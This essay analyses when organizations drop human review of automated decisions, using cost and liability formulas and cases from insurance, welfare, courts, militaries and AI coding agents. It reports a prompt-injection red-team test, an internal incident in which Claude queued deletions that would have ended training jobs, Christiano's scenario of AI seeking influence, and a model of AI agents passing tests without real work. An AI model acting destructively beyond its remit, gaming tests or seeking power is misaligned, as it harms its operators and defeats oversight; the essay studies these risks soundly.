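Suppose a check costs $5 and catches 80 per cent of errors, and each wrong decision does $1,000 of damage. An organization that bears the whole loss will keep checking software that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, because each check saves it $8 on average. If it bears only 5 per cent of the loss, it will stop checking even software that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, because each check then saves it only $4.

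| Share of the loss the organization bears | Checking pays if the error rate is above |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0.625 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 1.25 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 3.1 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 12.5 per cent |
| 0.5 per cent | (never pays) |

Reliability matters to both organizations, but the one that bears 5 per cent of the loss saves money by checking only when the error rate is above 12.5 per cent, twenty times the other's threshold of 0.625 per cent. At error rates between the two thresholds, that organization saves money by dropping a check that prevents more damage than it costs.

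The share *s* depends on the law, how many people complain and what a complaint costs the organization. It can be negative for an insurer. In the federal audit of Medicare Advantage, patients appealed 18 per cent of denied nursing admissions and won 95 per cent of the appeals. If wrong denials were appealed and overturned at the same rates, an insurer that wrongly refused 100 requests worth $1,000 each would pay for about 17 of them and keep about $83,000. Unless fines, lawsuits or lost customers cost it more than that, it would have no financial reason to look for its mistakes.

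The formula does not include the number of cases. If an office can hire reviewers at a steady wage, reviewing twice as many files costs twice as much and brings twice the benefit. The number of cases matters when reviewers are scarce, because checking one file then means leaving another unchecked.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, even conclude that volume gives a company more reason to check. In their model, a company that uses AI agents chooses its spending on checks to keep this total as low as possible:

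spending on checks + ℓ × (1 − τ) × unchecked share of the work × number of agents

Here τ measures how well the agents' goals match people's, and ℓ measures how much the company pays for the harm that unchecked agents do. The company spends more on checks when it has more agents or a higher ℓ, and less when the agents are better aligned. If ℓ is close to zero, spending falls to the minimum, however badly the agents behave. This result is theoretical and has no data behind it, but it is consistent with both views, since the quality of the agents affects spending only to the extent that the company pays for the harm.

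A company that wants careful checks still depends on the people who do them. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. In the paper's main example, the AI succeeds 65 per cent of the time and the worker 75 per cent.

Suppose the task takes the worker 2.5 units of effort, and she is bad at spotting the AI's errors. With the paper's other values, letting the AI do the task unchecked raises her payoff from 2.0 to 3.1 and lowers her employer's from 6.75 to 4.9. She therefore gives up her judgment to a system that is worse at the task than she is, even though she has no automation bias.

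The worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks she delegates, so she does best by delegating either all of them or none. A slight change in her skill or the AI's can therefore switch her from delegating everything to delegating nothing, or the reverse, and Huang and colleagues conclude that accountability can fail abruptly. That seems right for one worker, but in an office where people differ in skill, the share of errors caught could still decline gradually as one clerk after another stops checking.

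### Removing people from software that is often wrong

Michigan's fraud program is hard to reconcile with the view that a system's reliability decides when human judgment is removed. When the program worked alone, 93 per cent of its fraud findings were wrong, and the people it accused were fined. Officials may have believed the program was accurate, but in that case a badly mistaken belief about its reliability determined when they removed human judgment.

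Australia's officials had more warning, because their own trial of income averaging had found overpayments suspiciously often. They went ahead because they expected large savings. Years later the government had to repay the money, and so bore much more of the loss than its planners seem to have expected. The *s* in the formula is the share of the loss an organization expects to bear when it decides, and that estimate can be wrong. The Israeli officers' account of Lavender, which the military disputes, also fits the rival view, since they say the army let them stop checking names after a check of a sample found about a tenth of them wrong.

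The cost of a check can matter even to an organization that bears the whole loss from skipping it. Before Cigna added tests of the autonomic nervous system to its PxDx software, it paid for needless tests because a full review could cost a few hundred dollars per claim. The savings its staff expected from the software work out to roughly $135 per denial, so a full review would have cost more than it saved even if every one of those claims had been wrong.

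### Judges and programmers

Bail decisions don't fit either view. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, most judges did worse than the software would have, yet the court kept them.

The cost formula doesn't explain this either. It leaves out *f*, the share of right recommendations that a reviewer wrongly overrides. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, review pays only when

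s·L·[e·d − (1−e)·f] > C

The part in square brackets seems to have been negative for most of these judges, so by this formula the court should have dropped them even if their time had been free. It kept them because the law gives the decision to a judge, who also serves purposes other than accuracy, such as explaining to a defendant why he is going to jail.

Law can matter more than technology in the military too. An architect of defence surveillance systems told Bosch and colleagues that a person stays in the loop because national law requires a human to be responsible for lethal decisions, not because of the state of the technology. He expected the law to change quickly in an active conflict. If he is right, the legal protection is weakest during a conflict, when officers have the most targets to review.

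Claude Code is the best case for the view that reliability decides when human judgment is removed, because Anthropic measured its classifier against people before making automatic approval the default. Anthropic also hired a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to hide malicious instructions in material that the agent would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the recent Claude models in automatic mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded when those models ran without the extra safeguards, so the result is better evidence of the models' resistance than of the classifier's reliability. The test also didn't compare automatic mode with human reviewers.

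Anthropic uses automatic mode for its own work, so it bears the loss if an agent destroys something. Its employees told the software blogger Simon Willison that almost everyone at the company uses the mode. In one internal incident, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

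The cost formula can also explain this removal, because the classifier leaves very little for a person to catch. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused only 6 of 1,053 dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and does $1,000 of damage. A programmer clicking through prompts would then save about 0.6 cents per prompt beyond what the classifier saves, but the three seconds she spends on each one, at $60 an hour, cost 5 cents. If the damage were $100,000, she would save 57 cents per prompt, which is more than her time costs. This fits Anthropic's advice that people should still review high-stakes changes to production systems.

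The measurements explain when Anthropic changed the default, but not when its users stopped reviewing. Many had already switched the prompts off, even though the agent's mistakes would often have harmed them. They had no published comparison to go by, so they relied on their own impression of how often the agent went wrong.

### Where the operator bears the loss

If cost and liability determine when human judgment is removed, effective human review should last longest where an organization pays for its own mistakes and checking a decision costs much less than the damage from a mistake. Evidence for this is limited.

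The Chinese lender that Chen and colleagues studied loses money when its software approves a bad loan. It still let the AI decide alone for about two and a half years, though bearing the loss may have given it a reason to bring its officers back.

The consultant on underwater robots told Bosch and colleagues about engineers who gave a robot more autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. In a later test, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop. The consultant strongly supports keeping people in the loop in the energy industry for now, and a company that could lose such a vehicle has good reason to keep someone watching it.

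A retail bank in the same study requires a human in the loop for every AI system. Bosch and colleagues consider some of the resulting friction unnecessary, because the bank gives its AI so little authority that the extensive safeguards limit its usefulness. Their interviewee said the bank deliberately accepts this friction in exchange for lower risk. But banks also have to satisfy regulators, so we can't tell from this case how much of the bank's caution comes from bearing its own losses and how much comes from the law.

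The interviews took place in March and April 2026 and were about generative AI, so they can't show that review has lasted for long. They also cover what organizations require but not how many errors their reviewers catch, so the bank's human in the loop could be someone like Jonas.

Airlines have relied for decades on optimization programs whose inner workings they can't see, according to a developer of crew-planning software. He thinks trust should come from continually measuring the results. An airline loses money when a bad plan leaves a flight without a crew, so an operator that bears the loss may prefer measuring results to reviewing each decision.

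A change in the law could provide a better test. If a state began to fine insurers for every wrongly denied claim, *s* would rise while the software stayed the same. If reviewers' catch rates then rose in that state but not in neighbouring ones, that would be good evidence that liability affects human review independently of the software's reliability.

### Harm after people stop checking

A system's reliability can determine how much harm follows the removal of human judgment, even if it had no influence on when that judgment was removed. If nobody checks the decisions, the total loss is N·e·L, where *N* is the number of decisions, *e* is the error rate and *L* is the loss per mistake. For 100,000 decisions at $1,000 per mistake, that is $1 million if the system is wrong 1 per cent of the time and $10 million if it is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

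Removing reviewers adds only the damage they would have prevented, N·e·d·L. With a 10 per cent error rate, this is $8 million if they catch 80 per cent of errors and zero if they catch none.

More accurate software can also do more damage in total if an organization uses it for more cases. A program that is wrong in 10 per cent of 20,000 cases makes 2,000 mistakes, but one that is wrong in 1 per cent of 300,000 cases makes 3,000. The share *s* doesn't appear in these calculations because passing the loss on to claimants doesn't reduce it.

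### Does anyone still measure reliability?

Reviewers who actually check recommendations also show an organization how reliable its software is. Suppose employers change how they report wages, and the benefits software's error rate rises from 1 to 10 per cent. Marta now rejects 80 wrong recommendations in every 1,000 files instead of 8, and her supervisor will probably ask why. Jonas confirms every recommendation before and after the change, so his entries in the log look the same.

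The office could still find out from complaints, but not everyone who loses money complains. Bosch and colleagues note that judging a system by its results works well when feedback is quick and badly when failures go unnoticed. An airline that uses software to find a replacement for a sick pilot sees the result almost at once, whereas an insurer may never hear from a patient who accepts a wrong denial.

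Measuring reliability costs much less than reviewing everything. Competent staff could decide 300 randomly chosen files again for $1,500, at $5 per file. If they recognized every error, they would find about three if the software were wrong 1 per cent of the time and about 30 if it were wrong 10 per cent of the time. An office that bears little of the loss from errors may still be unwilling to pay for this check.

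Catalini and colleagues warn that using one AI to check another can create false confidence when both have the same blind spots. A telecoms architect in the study by Bosch and colleagues wanted one AI system to write the code and another to write the safeguards around it, much as software companies avoid having developers test their own work.

### Gradual loss of human control

The AI safety researchers Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control by handing over decisions to AI across a whole society, even if no AI seizes power.

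They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work. A government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers has reason to educate its citizens and keep their support. If AI does that work, the government needs its citizens less. People who lose their wages also lose much of their power as consumers.

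Companies that profit from replacing workers could then spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which would make further replacement easier. Eventually, people might be unable to influence important decisions or even to secure food and housing. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how likely this is.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano describes two ways people could lose control. In the first, machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that can be measured than goals that can't. For example, a police force might reduce the number of reported crimes by hiding its failures and discouraging complaints, without preventing any crime. People could fix such problems for a while, but eventually the systems would become too complex for human reasoning to correct. There might be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

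In the second, training produces AI systems that seek influence for themselves and behave well as long as doing so helps them gain it. Leaders might one day discover that they control their armies and bureaucracies in name only.

Cigna's productivity scores resemble the first problem on a small scale. They were based on closed cases because those are easy to count, and according to Debby Day, some doctors responded by closing cases without checking them. This didn't require advanced AI, but Christiano's scenario goes much further because it involves AI that people can no longer understand or correct.

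### How capable would AI have to be?

Kulveit and colleagues say that "more competitive machine alternatives" to people would drive people's loss of influence. They expect that AI will eventually make better and faster decisions than people, and that companies that insist on strict human oversight will lose to rivals that don't. But an AI can be more competitive because it is cheaper, even if its decisions are worse.

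Suppose a human decision costs $5 more than an AI's, and a mistake again does $1,000 of damage. An organization that bears the whole loss would switch to the AI only if the AI's error rate were at most half a percentage point higher than the person's. If the organization bore only 5 per cent of the loss, it would accept an error rate up to ten percentage points higher. A person who is right 95 per cent of the time could then lose her job to an AI that is right 86 per cent of the time.

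Competition may strengthen this effect. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) observes that AI agents often reduce the cost of producing something more than they reduce the cost of verifying it. If a report costs $100 to write and $5 to check, a company that skips the check saves less than 5 per cent. If an agent writes the report for $1, skipping the check saves 83 per cent. A company that still checked its reports would then find it much harder to compete with a rival that didn't, unless customers could tell the difference. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a similar danger, in which teams of people and AI outcompete others on efficiency while their work drifts away from human values.

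People could therefore stop judging many decisions before AI can judge them as well as people do. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI risks, lists the AI competence needed for gradual loss of control as "variable".

But this is only the first part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Jonas no longer judges cases, but he still earns a wage, pays taxes and can vote or strike. Nominal reviewers like him have lost influence over decisions but kept their economic role, and much of the argument depends on people losing that role. An AI that replaced most workers would have to do their jobs well enough to keep the economy running, which is much harder than producing recommendations that a clerk confirms without reading.

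The removals described so far were also reversible. Michigan put its staff back in charge of fraud decisions, Poland scrapped its profiling software, and the Chinese lender brought back its officers. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that this would change if people delegated work to something like 100 billion AI workers, because together those systems would be far more powerful than humans and people would have no other way to get the work done. A mediocre system can displace human judgment in one office, but the loss would probably become permanent across a society only if people could neither replace nor overrule the AI.

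### Resistance and market forces

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for treating technology as the main driver of history. He argues that they include feedback that worsens the problem but omit feedback that slows it, such as protest, political conflict and changes in how people see AI. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss whether people would notice and resist, but expect economic pressure to weaken that resistance.

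The lawsuits by Uber's drivers and Cigna's patients, and the government's retreat over Robodebt, are evidence for Jedlička's side. But in these cases people resisted after the harm had happened, and they first had to find out how the decisions were made, which is harder when there is a nominal reviewer. Resistance can also lead to more nominal review, if people demand a human in the loop and the organization hires another reviewer like Jonas.

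Market forces could also limit AI misbehavior. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models AI agents that spend part of their computing capacity on an unauthorized task, such as passing a test without doing the real work. In the model, as agents divert more capacity, companies need fewer workers and wages fall. Useful AI work then becomes more profitable, which gives agents whose goals include profit a reason to return to it.

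This brake weakens when diverted capacity raises the risk of a loss that hits every company at once. Each company treats that risk as fixed when it invests, even though its own agents add to it. This is the same problem as a low *s*. In Pinter's model, more spending on verification does not necessarily help, because it raises wages and makes useful AI work less profitable. A small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to verification can help. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates implied little diversion for now. Such estimates are weak evidence about the real economy, especially when they come from the kind of system being modeled.

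Kulveit and colleagues call for research into the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically weakened. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice small losses of control until they have already given up their authority, and suggests tracking changes over time. Researchers who only counted the decisions that still have a human reviewer would see no change when Marta's work turned into Jonas's. To detect it, they would have to measure catch rates repeatedly in the same organizations.
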